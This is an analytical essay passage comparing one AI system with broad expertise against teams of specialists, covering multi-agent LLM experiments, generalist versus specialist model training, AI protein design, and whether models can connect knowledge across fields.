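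### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known mathematical argument for teams is a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, exactly one of which is best. Each solver has a method that starts from some solution and moves to one at least as good, until the method can't improve it any further. Three assumptions do most of the work:

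- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a group is stuck on a solution that isn't the best, some type of solver can improve it.
- The group's members come from a large pool that contains every type of solver, and one type is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group picked at random beats an equally large group of the best individual solvers. In a big enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random group almost certainly contains every type, so whenever one member gets stuck, another can improve the solution, until the group reaches the best one.

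The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The proof supports her objection, because it assumes that a group with every type of solver always succeeds and that a group of identical solvers sometimes fails. It doesn't show that a diverse team beats a strong team whose members aren't identical, or that real people can recognise an improvement when a colleague suggests it.

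The theorem also doesn't show that a team is better than the uniform expert, because the result depends on the variety of methods and not on how many people hold them. One mind that knew every solver's method could apply them in turn and reach the same solution, though it might take longer. The uniform expert could still fall short if it had only the best specialist's method in each field, since several rival approaches within one field may be useful.

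### Several AI agents against one

It is almost impossible to give a human team and a single person the same knowledge and the same amount of time to think. Researchers can come close with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. A team can consist of copies of one model, so differences in ability don't affect the comparison.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent. The last two columns below show how much more or less often the best and worst kinds of team succeeded, relative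 to the single agent.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Adding agents had almost no effect on average across all the tasks and kinds of team (−0.3%), but the effect varied enormously from task to task. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material one search at a time and didn't cover enough of it. In *Minecraft*, making an object takes about three steps, each depending on the one before. The team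 split these steps among a researcher, an inventory checker and a builder, though only the builder was necessary.

Kim and colleagues also measured how many extra turns agents take when they communicate. One agent needed about 7 turns to do a task, while three agents debating as equals needed 26 in total and succeeded about as often (48% of the time, compared with 47%). Total turns rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. The exponent would be 1 if communication took no extra turns, and about 2 if every pair of agents had to talk. However, the curve was fitted to averages over very different kinds of team, and three agents that never communicated used only 11 turns.

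Teams mostly helped where a single agent was weak. The researchers estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further cases. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), treats it as a rule of thumb for choosing a design rather than a universal principle. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. If the rule still holds, newer models should gain less from teamwork on the same tasks, though people will also give them harder tasks.

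### What a team of copies can't add

There is a mathematical reason to expect one mind to win when it already knows everything. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see and *M* the messages that a team's members send each other. The team works out *M* from *C*, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality,

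*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't create any. An agent that has *C* could always write the team's messages itself and then answer as the team would, so the lowest error rate it can achieve is no higher than the team's.

The proof applies to the uniform expert because that expert knows whatever the specialists know. But it covers information, not effort, and it assumes that the single mind uses its information perfectly. A mind that loses track of material from a hundred fields could do worse than a team that divides the material sensibly. Tran and Kiela point out that language models use long texts imperfectly, so a team can sometimes do better.

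In their tests, a single agent had a small advantage. The questions required chaining several facts together, and the models could use only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) for thinking. At 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, a debating team 38.0%, and a chain of agents that passed messages along 37.6%. At 100 tokens, the debating team scored 37% and the single agent 29%, but the models did hardly any useful reasoning at that limit.

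Many of the advantages published for teams disappear in fair comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that had a comparable budget or could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among five separate attempts was right 74.7% of the time. After the five agents debated, the vote's accuracy fell to 71.5%, a loss of about two-fifths of the gain from voting.

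A simple model in *PACE* explains how a conversation can do harm. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects a share *a* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. If a share *p* of the agents is right beforehand, the share that is right afterwards is

*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 30% and *b* at 10%, that threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 60%, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. This resembles the finding that teams help weak agents and hurt strong ones. It looks bad for a team of top experts, but *b* should be very small if people leave each question to the colleague who knows most about it.

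AI agents are poor at deferring to experts. Pappu and colleagues put four models in a team, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. On difficult question sets, the teams scored between 6% and 41% below their best member. Telling them who the expert was helped only a little, because the others kept looking for a compromise between the expert's answer and their own. Larger teams did worse. Human teams usually match a known expert, so these losses are better evidence of how current models behave than of how a hospital or an engineering firm would perform. The habit of compromise also limited the damage a saboteur in the team could do.

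Specialists can tell each other things they don't already know, but the agents in most of these tests start with the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication cannot add any information under that condition.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested a team whose roles were closer to real specialisation, in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. One agent talked to the customer, another had sole use of the database and other tools, and a third advised on company policy. The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than that of a single agent that did everything. Even in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted that a team would help, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower.

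The cause was plainly coordination loss. The agent that planned the work had never seen the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change something weren't carried out exactly as written. Better design could have avoided some of this, so 28 points overestimates the loss that specialisation makes unavoidable. The models were also fairly small. But removing the limit on the team's budget only brought it level with the single agent, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

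In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent with a library of skills did about as well as a team, faster and with far fewer tokens. Once the library grew past a certain size, however, the agent became worse at choosing the right skill, mainly because some of the skills resembled each other. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped. The uniform expert would presumably face some version of this problem, because it would have to decide which of its many fields a question calls for. Nobody knows how much this would impair an expert that also had top human judgement.

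Some tasks favour groups over a single agent. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), a single agent used tokens most efficiently on common-sense reasoning questions, but groups were more efficient at story writing and reducing stereotypes.

### Clues that nobody mentions

Specialists who know who the expert is can ask that person, so a team's hardest problems are those that no single member can answer. Psychologists study a mild version called a hidden profile. In an example from Pappu and colleagues, a group has to rank four candidates for student president. The information that everybody shares points to the wrong candidate, and each member also knows something that the others don't. They can find the right candidate only by pooling everything they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for such a problem among AI agents and had them debate it, the agents did worse than random guessing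 among the four options.

*PACE* also contains a more extreme case. Three people each learn a random yes or no, and the question is whether the number of yeses is odd. Even two of these facts together give no hint of the answer, but all three settle it. The three people need only a few seconds if they know that their facts belong together, but otherwise they have no reason to meet.

The uniform expert knows all three facts, but it still has to discover that they belong together. If it knew 1,000 facts in each of 100 fields, it would have about 170 trillion sets of three to try, so breadth is almost no help when there are no hints about which facts to combine. When the hints are strong, a specialist will notice them and phone a colleague. One mind should have its greatest advantage when the hints are weak, such as a detail that seems too minor for the oncologist to mention but would catch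 the attention of an oncologist who also designs chips. None of these experiments measures how many valuable problems are like that.

### How much would one head gain?

On ordinary projects, a team of *n* specialists falls behind one uniform expert when it loses more than 1 − 1/*n* of its time to coordination, assuming they all work the same hours and are otherwise equally productive. The table also gives the estimated threshold for a uniform expert that works around the clock while each specialist works 2,000 hours a year.

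| Specialists | Time the team can lose, equal hours | Time the team can lose, uniform expert never stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 67% | already behind |
| 5 | 80% | 12% |
| 10 | 90% | 56% |
| 50 | 98% | 91% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 98% |

Three of the debating agents that Kim and colleagues tested needed 26 turns for work that one agent did in 7, a coordination loss of 72%. Extending their curve to ten agents gives 157 turns, a loss of 95%. Both losses exceed the break-even point for equal hours. If human specialists coordinated that badly, the uniform expert would finish 1.2 times as fast as three of them and 2.2 times as fast as ten.

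Those tasks took a single agent only a few steps, though, so nobody would assign ten people to them. On a large project that divides well, the waste should be much smaller. If 200 specialists lost half their time to meetings and misunderstandings, they would still put in 200,000 useful hours a year, 23 times as many as a uniform expert working around the clock. In the financial tasks, a team of copies did 1.8 times as well as a single agent, with no more computing power.

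The uniform expert should do best against a small team on work where each step depends on the last and draws on several fields at once, such as designing an implant whose chip, materials and biology all constrain each other. In the *Minecraft* tasks, the clearest example of dependent steps, one agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the best kind of team and 3.3 times as often as the worst. With a lead that size, the uniform expert would pass the second bar on such work, but perhaps not by the wide margin that "qualitatively superhuman" requires. To widen that margin, it would have to find valuable connections that the specialists would never think to discuss.

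## Do generalist AI systems beat specialist ones?

The uniform expert has every specialist's skill by definition, but AI developers have to train those skills into a single model, where they may interfere with each other. One question is whether a model can hold many specialties without becoming worse at any of them. If it can, it will cover more fields than a specialist does. A separate question is whether holding many specialties also makes the model better at each one than a specialist would be. If so, a model that learned a hundred fields would surpass the best specialist in each.

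### How general models overtook the early specialists

Researchers found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT, a specialist model, on most of the financial tasks they compared, such as judging the tone of news and answering questions about company reports. The financial company Bloomberg had trained BloombergGPT just months earlier, in 2023, when many people expected specialists to win. The model had 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and about half of its training text was financial.

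A generalist model also beat a specialist one in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) improved GPT-4's prompts without giving it extra medical training. For each question, they gave it similar questions with solutions, had it reason step by step, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer options shuffled. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine.

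These results are now dated, and they did not isolate the effect of breadth, because GPT-4 was by all accounts far larger than BloombergGPT and cost far more to train. Nobody built a financial specialist of GPT-4's size, and one might have beaten it.

A comparison from 2025 comes closer, because one company made both systems. OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 further training in programming and added a hand-written procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The resulting system, o1-ioi, generated thousands of programs for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones and chose which to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, in the middle of the human field. It reached the gold-medal standard only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The later general model o3 had no such procedure, but it scored about 396 on the same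 problems with 50 submissions per problem, well above the gold threshold. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program to check the output of its fast one.

But o3 had also been through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely, and this training included programming. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against hand-built procedures than against specialised training.

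Something similar happened in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. However, the 2025 problems were different, and Google had given the Gemini version special training in theorem-proving.

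### Building a generalist out of specialists

Developers now often train specialist models first and then combine them, usually through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one base model in areas such as mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. It then trained a single general model on examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek reported that this model performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), Qwen3.5-Omni was trained in a similar way.

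For its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept most of this process but replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answer to, say, a maths problem, rather than copying texts that the specialists wrote, as in ordinary distillation. At each step of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word closer to those of the maths specialist, which corrects the mistakes that the student itself makes.

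The clearest figures on how the process affects performance come from a small model. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, gave it general training, and then used reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into five specialists. The researchers distilled the five into one model and also trained another model on all five fields at once. The table shows scores on one test per field and the average across all nine tests in the study.

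| Test | Specialist in that field | Five specialists distilled into one | One model trained on all five fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
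| Average of all nine tests | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

These models combined five specialties with almost no loss in skill. They were slightly worse than their teachers at programming and slightly better at nearly everything else. The distilled model is in effect a small-scale uniform expert, measured against its own teachers rather than the best living humans.

The evidence that breadth made the model better is weaker. The maths specialist happened to beat the science specialist at science, scoring 58.5 on the GPQA test. Using whichever of the five specialists did best on each test would give an average of 60.8, only 0.8 points below the distilled model and 0.4 below the mixed model. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the three-point gain in mathematics amounts to about one more correct answer.

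How developers combine the specialists matters more than these small gains. Averaging the five specialists' parameters produced a model that scored 53.7. The original model had scored 48.0 before it was specialised, so averaging kept less than half of what the specialists had gained. Merging methods that resolve conflicts between the specialists' changes reached about 61.

Training on everything at once took 58% of the computing time of the separate runs plus distillation, but it made the model worse at judging its own work, which the test scores don't show. The researchers asked each model to judge whether its own solutions were right, showing it the full reasoning. The general model they started from averaged 83.3 on this task and the distilled model 81.0, while the mixed model averaged 58.1. On instruction following, the mixed model scored 27.5 because it tended to approve a solution whose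 reasoning stated the right plan even when the final text broke the rules. A system working in a hundred fields would need this kind of judgement to sort good ideas from bad ones.

*To Mix or To Merge* also reports that the general models learned to solve a somewhat different set of problems from the specialists, except in mathematics, where the sets overlapped heavily. The researchers interpret this as a sign that learning fields together produces new abilities. But their measure of overlap also falls when a general model fails on problems that a specialist had mastered, so it can't distinguish new abilities from lost ones.

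### Which fields help each other?

Training an AI model in one field improves its performance in some other fields much more than in others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six fields, using 3,000 problems from each. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained only on other fields. They improved very little at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables unless they trained on those tasks directly.

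The researchers suspect that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped bring out that knowledge. If so, part of the apparent transfer is practice in one field bringing out knowledge the model already had in another.

The benefit of practice in other fields also depended on difficulty: it readily improved performance on easy maths and programming tests, but helped much less on hard ones and almost not at all on the hardest tasks. This weak transfer to the hardest tasks resembles the finding that human experts rely on patterns specific to their field, and it counts against the idea that breadth raises peak skill.

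Training a model to reach peak skill in one field could even make it worse in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder maths problems, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on a simple programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

They then trained a 32-billion-parameter generalist on their full collection of problems and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths-focused model built on the same base. The generalist averaged 54.2 over 17 tests, against 47.5 for the maths-focused model. Its lead was much larger on one kind of logic puzzle, where it scored 45.2 and the maths-focused model 0.5. However, the maths-focused model did better on the AIME, by 47.5 to 34.9, and in graduate-level science. The two models had different training data and different amounts of training, so the generalist's breadth may not be the reason it scored lower in those areas.

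Transfer can also run in only one direction. *To Mix or To Merge* merged specialists in pairs. Adding the programming specialist to the maths specialist raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3, but adding the maths specialist to the programming specialist lowered the programming score from 65.0 to 60.4. The best pair for programming combined the programming specialist with the specialist in using software tools. It scored 66.5, compared with 60.8 for all five specialists merged by the same method.

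The order of training also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a model trained on logic, then mathematics, then science did much better than one trained in the reverse order. Practice in science consistently interfered with logical reasoning. Practice in almost any other field improved the model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved unless it practised them directly.

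These effects show that the benefit of training on several fields depends on more than how many there are. A training method that mixes or spaces the material differently might still avoid the conflict between science and logic. In studies of five or six fields, careful training kept the losses small. Cheng and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether interference stays negligible as the number and variety of fields grow, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with a hundred.

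### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue against aiming for general AI at all. They hold that even human ability isn't general. In their view, people are good at what mattered for their survival and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player in history, but they consider him good only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

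Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to an earlier version of this argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

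The paper argues that because resources are limited, an AI system that devotes all its training and capacity to one task should do better at it than a system that also has to learn unrelated tasks. Learning tasks with a shared structure together can improve performance on each, but other tasks compete for the same parameters and pull training in conflicting directions. The paper also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The paper's main practical example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold made dramatic progress with an architecture and training designed for that one task. The paper concludes that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

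The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which are meaningless noise, so it doesn't show that a generalist must lose to specialists on real ones. Problems in oncology, law and chip design belong to a tiny, highly structured subset. They are described in the same languages and often with the same mathematics, so a single method may well suit them all.

The point about limited resources is much stronger, and a simple model shows how far it reaches. Let *C* be a training budget and *n* the number of fields, and suppose that an hour of training in one field is worth *t* hours of training in any other. A generalist that divides its budget equally then has, in each field, the equivalent of

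*C*/*n* + *t*(*C* − *C*/*n*)

hours of training. A specialist that spends the whole budget on one field has *C*, which is more whenever *t* is below 1. With five fields and *t* at 0.1, the generalist has only 28% as much effective training in a given field as that specialist. So at an equal budget, the specialist wins in its own field unless outside training is as good as training in the field itself.

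But if five specialists have to share the budget, each gets only *C*/5, and the generalist has 1.4 times as much effective training as each of them. With a hundred fields, it has 10.9 times as much. If *t* is zero, as it nearly was for the hardest tasks Cheng and colleagues tested, the generalist has only as much effective training as each specialist on a shared budget. If *t* is negative, it has less.

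Both sides can cite good evidence because, under the model, a developer who cares about one task and can spend the whole budget on it should build a specialist, while one who needs many fields from a single budget should build a generalist. In *To Mix or To Merge*, an example of the second case, a mixed run of 1,000 steps beat five single-field runs of 200 steps each by an average of 4.15 points.

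The formula leaves out that a field can run out of useful training material. There is only so much text about, say, the law of a small country. Once a specialist has learned all of it, a bigger training budget helps it little, while a generalist can keep improving in other fields, and some of that improvement can carry over to this one. This could be one reason GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods which rely on human knowledge of a field. They say it doesn't conflict with specialisation. Future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from concentrating on proteins. This distinction is fair, and it means that o3's win over o1-ioi does little to refute them,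 because it was largely a win over hand-built procedures.

They also count a single model as specialised if it sends different inputs to different groups of its parameters, as many large models now do. This mostly removes the dispute over whether one system can have expertise in every field, since a uniform expert could be specialised inside. But internal specialisation matters for compounding, because a system whose specialised parts never exchanged anything would be equivalent to a team of specialists.

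Chess engines and AlphaFold are evidence about skill above the human level, which the uniform expert doesn't have. It would lose to a chess engine just as Carlsen does. A human team may use both tools, and so may the uniform expert, so narrow systems don't obviously favour either side at the second bar.

### Who designs the better protein?

Specialist AI systems had their best-known success after chess with proteins, so a general model that designs proteins is an interesting test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. The goal of the main experiment was to make binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. For one target, the model first suggested how the binder and the target protein might fit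 together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow that fit.

GPT-6.2 designed only the protein shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for the laboratory, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, but only three of the five targets were the same in both studies, and targets vary enormously in difficulty. In OpenAI's test, two targets accounted for 26 of the 35 successes and another had only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

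The general models did better in a second experiment, where they redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind to the target. Of 182 redesigned sequences, 128 (70%) still bound. This task is easier than designing a new binder because the original antibody already works.

In computer tests, the results depended on the task. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly in a protein 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing a protein around a fixed structural feature, but an unreleased OpenAI research model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with RFdiffusion's 27.8%. The general models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino-acid sequence, which is AlphaFold's task. OpenAI also warned that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark material.

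A general model now beats a respected specialist on some narrow tasks but not on others. Specialists have also improved. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports a success rate of 63.5% for binders to one target and 40–50% for another group, though it used a different set of targets from OpenAI's.

A general model can also leave the specialised work to specialised tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran whole design campaigns for 24 to 48 hours. The models researched each target, chose where on its surface the protein should bind, installed open-source design programs and ranked the results. Outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets.

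One target, a protein called RBX1, had recently been used in an open design competition, where 9 of 245 entries bound to it. Claude made 90 designs, and 28 bound. Its best design bound about 12 times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory measured the two side by side. Such comparisons with human designers on the same problem are rare, but the entrants in an open competition aren't a coordinated team of top experts. The models also worked from a 16,000-word prompt, about a third of which was scientific guidance on how to run a campaign, so people supplied some of the expertise.

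The experiment also hints that dividing attention hurts performance. Mythos Preview succeeded 35.1% of the time when it worked on one target per session and 26.7% when it handled 14 at once. Focusing on one target may have helped, but the larger budget per target may have too. A single target had a computing budget of $10,000, while the 14 shared $50,000, or about $3,600 each.

Developers still see a use for specialisation. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a version of its models for the life sciences. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes an update that combines the general abilities of GPT-5.5 with stronger skills in drug discovery. When the first version came out, heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported that it led all available models on a test of bioinformatics. On a second benchmark, covering literature review and the design of experiments, it beat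 the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks. That is a modest gain from specialising, and most of GPT-Rosalind's ability comes from the general model it is built on.

### Breadth or scale?

In nearly every case where a general model beat a specialist, the general model was also bigger or newer. Specialists benefit from scale too. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that GPT-4b micro, a model trained specifically on proteins, improved predictably on protein benchmarks as its size and data grew, much as general language models do on text. So a large generalist beating a small specialist doesn't show that breadth helps.

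General models can also get better at a specialist task while their breadth stays about the same. GPT-6.2 doesn't obviously cover more fields than GPT-5.6, yet it scored 0.57 to GPT-5.6's 0.41 on ranking how mutations affect a protein's stability. The unreleased model that overtook RFdiffusion was likewise a stronger general model than GPT-6.2, with no sign that it was broader. Size, better training or more practice with proteins may explain these gains, but the addition of new fields doesn't.

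Isolating the effect of breadth would require comparing two models of the same size with the same training in one field, one of which also trains in others. The mixed model's 4.15-point advantage in *To Mix or To Merge* is about the closest evidence available, since that model had on average as much practice per field as each single-field model. But it also had five times as many training steps in total, so some of its gain may have come from more training of any kind. A maths specialist trained for all 1,000 steps would have been a useful control.

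On present evidence, breadth has mostly allowed AI systems to handle more fields. It has raised skill by a few points in closely related fields, such as mathematics and programming, and has helped least on the hardest problems. The best performance in individual fields has improved mainly through scale and practice in the field itself. Breadth does help pay for scale, because a company can recover the cost of an enormous model from customers in every industry rather than from oncologists alone, for example. But this commercial advantage would not add to the abilities of a system with top human skill in every field.

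The more important result for the uniform expert is that a model could combine five specialties with hardly any loss. This suggests that one mind could hold what a small team of specialists knows, but it gives little indication of how valuable that would be. Each of the nine tests in that study, like nearly all the others here, covers a single field, so a model could match every specialist on all of them and still be unable to use its knowledge of chemistry to solve a problem in law.

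## Can AI models combine what they know from different fields?

Language models had memorised more chemistry, law and medicine than any person long before they were good at any of these subjects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that held almost all written human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when facts about the same symptom pointed to a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the question in *Dwarkesh's Question*, published on Marginal Revolution in February 2025. In 2023 Tabarrok had quipped that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel reported hearing no good answers.

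The models of 2023 and 2024 already had knowledge from many fields, which is a problem for the view that broad knowledge compounds. If they found no valuable connections between those fields, then either few remain to be found or knowing two facts is very different from connecting them. People have trouble connecting facts too. In one experiment, most people who had read a story about a general attacking a fortress failed to apply it to a problem about treating a tumour.

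But those models had poor judgement, rather like the programs that ranked fish oil 1,025th among possible links to Raynaud's syndrome. The uniform expert doesn't have that weakness, so it might succeed where they failed. Its chances depend on why they failed.

### Why did so much knowledge produce so little?

Tabarrok's quip can be taken seriously, because most people ask chatbots questions that already have answers. Someone who asks how to treat Raynaud's gets the textbook treatment, and only someone who already suspects a link would ask about fish oil. But a user can ask for a new idea without knowing what it is, for instance by asking which existing drugs might work against a given disease. Google and the research organisation FutureHouse built systems that answer such requests, and by 2025 some of the resulting ideas had held up in the laboratory. So part of the problem was that people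 didn't ask, but that can't be all of it, because people usually notice connections without being asked.

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, starts from this difference. A human brain keeps working when it has nothing to do, and now and then it throws up an idea unrelated to anything its owner was thinking about. A chatbot computes only when it receives a prompt, and only about that prompt. Gwern proposes giving models a background process with four steps:

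1. The system picks two pieces of text at random from a store of facts.
2. A generator model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a similar problem in two fields.
3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system adds the best ideas to the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

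The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. It mostly combines facts two at a time. If a pair makes a useful idea, the loop stores that idea and can later combine it with a third fact. This wouldn't work for a problem like the three yes-or-no facts, where no two facts give any hint of the answer, but Gwern suspects such combinations are too rare to be worth looking for.

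Almost all pairs of ideas are useless, so the process would be expensive. Gwern guesses, based on people, that it would take at most roughly 20 times as much daydreaming as ordinary work. Few customers would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, though a research laboratory might.

A rough calculation suggests that thinking of connections is much cheaper than testing them. If the store holds 1,000 facts from each of 100 fields, it contains about 5 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, considering every pair once costs $5 million. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, and the critic passes all the valuable pairs but also one worthless pair in 1,000. It then passes about 5,000 good ideas and 5 million worthless ones. At $1 million per test, the price assumed earlier, each good idea costs about $1 billion to find. A critic that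 passed only one worthless pair in 100,000 would reduce that to $11 million. Daydreaming by a model with poor judgement would therefore mostly produce worthless ideas to test.

Gwern also suggests a rival explanation, that models have a form of amnesia. Their parameters stay fixed during use, so they can't build on what they worked out yesterday, and Gwern knows of no person with this kind of amnesia who produced a major new idea. But FutureHouse's system made its discovery without changing its models' parameters, by passing the results of one round of experiments to the next as text. It didn't daydream either. It did start from a disease, though, so it could only find connections to that disease. A daydreaming system might still find things that nobody would have requested.

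Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf recalls being an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but then being shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. Wolf thinks language models are similar because they do "manifold filling", which means filling the gaps between things people already know, whereas breakthroughs come from asking whether everyone is wrong. Copernicus, for example, had to contradict nearly everything astronomers had written. Wolf made the same point in Fortune (2025), saying that inventing Go was harder than mastering it, impressive as that is.

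One of Wolf's own examples, the use of CRISPR for gene editing, fits the theory poorly. Wolf counts it as a paradigm shift, while Amodei uses it to argue that better connections between known facts would speed up biology. Doudna and Charpentier saw another use for bacterial immunity without having to reject what biologists believed about it, and broad knowledge might help people find such uses. Special relativity is a much better example for Wolf, because Einstein had to give up a common-sense assumption about time.

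The blogger Andy Masley distinguishes between producing new knowledge and inventing new concepts. New knowledge is easy to produce, since even estimating how many pieces of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of a railway station yields a fact that probably nobody knew. But Masley finds it hard to imagine current kinds of model inventing negative numbers if their training data had contained no hint of them. Combining existing ideas requires only the ability to produce new knowledge. So if Wolf is right, a broad AI system could still find overlooked drugs, but it would miss the rare ideas that change how people think about a subject.

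The uniform expert is, by definition, as good at questioning assumptions as the best living human in each field, so Wolf's objection applies only to how people would recognise such a system. The usual tests have questions with known answers, so a model could match top experts on all of them and still resemble Wolf the student. Wolf suggests hiding a recent discovery from a model and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions, but admits this is difficult because models train on almost everything.

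### Can models join two things they already know?

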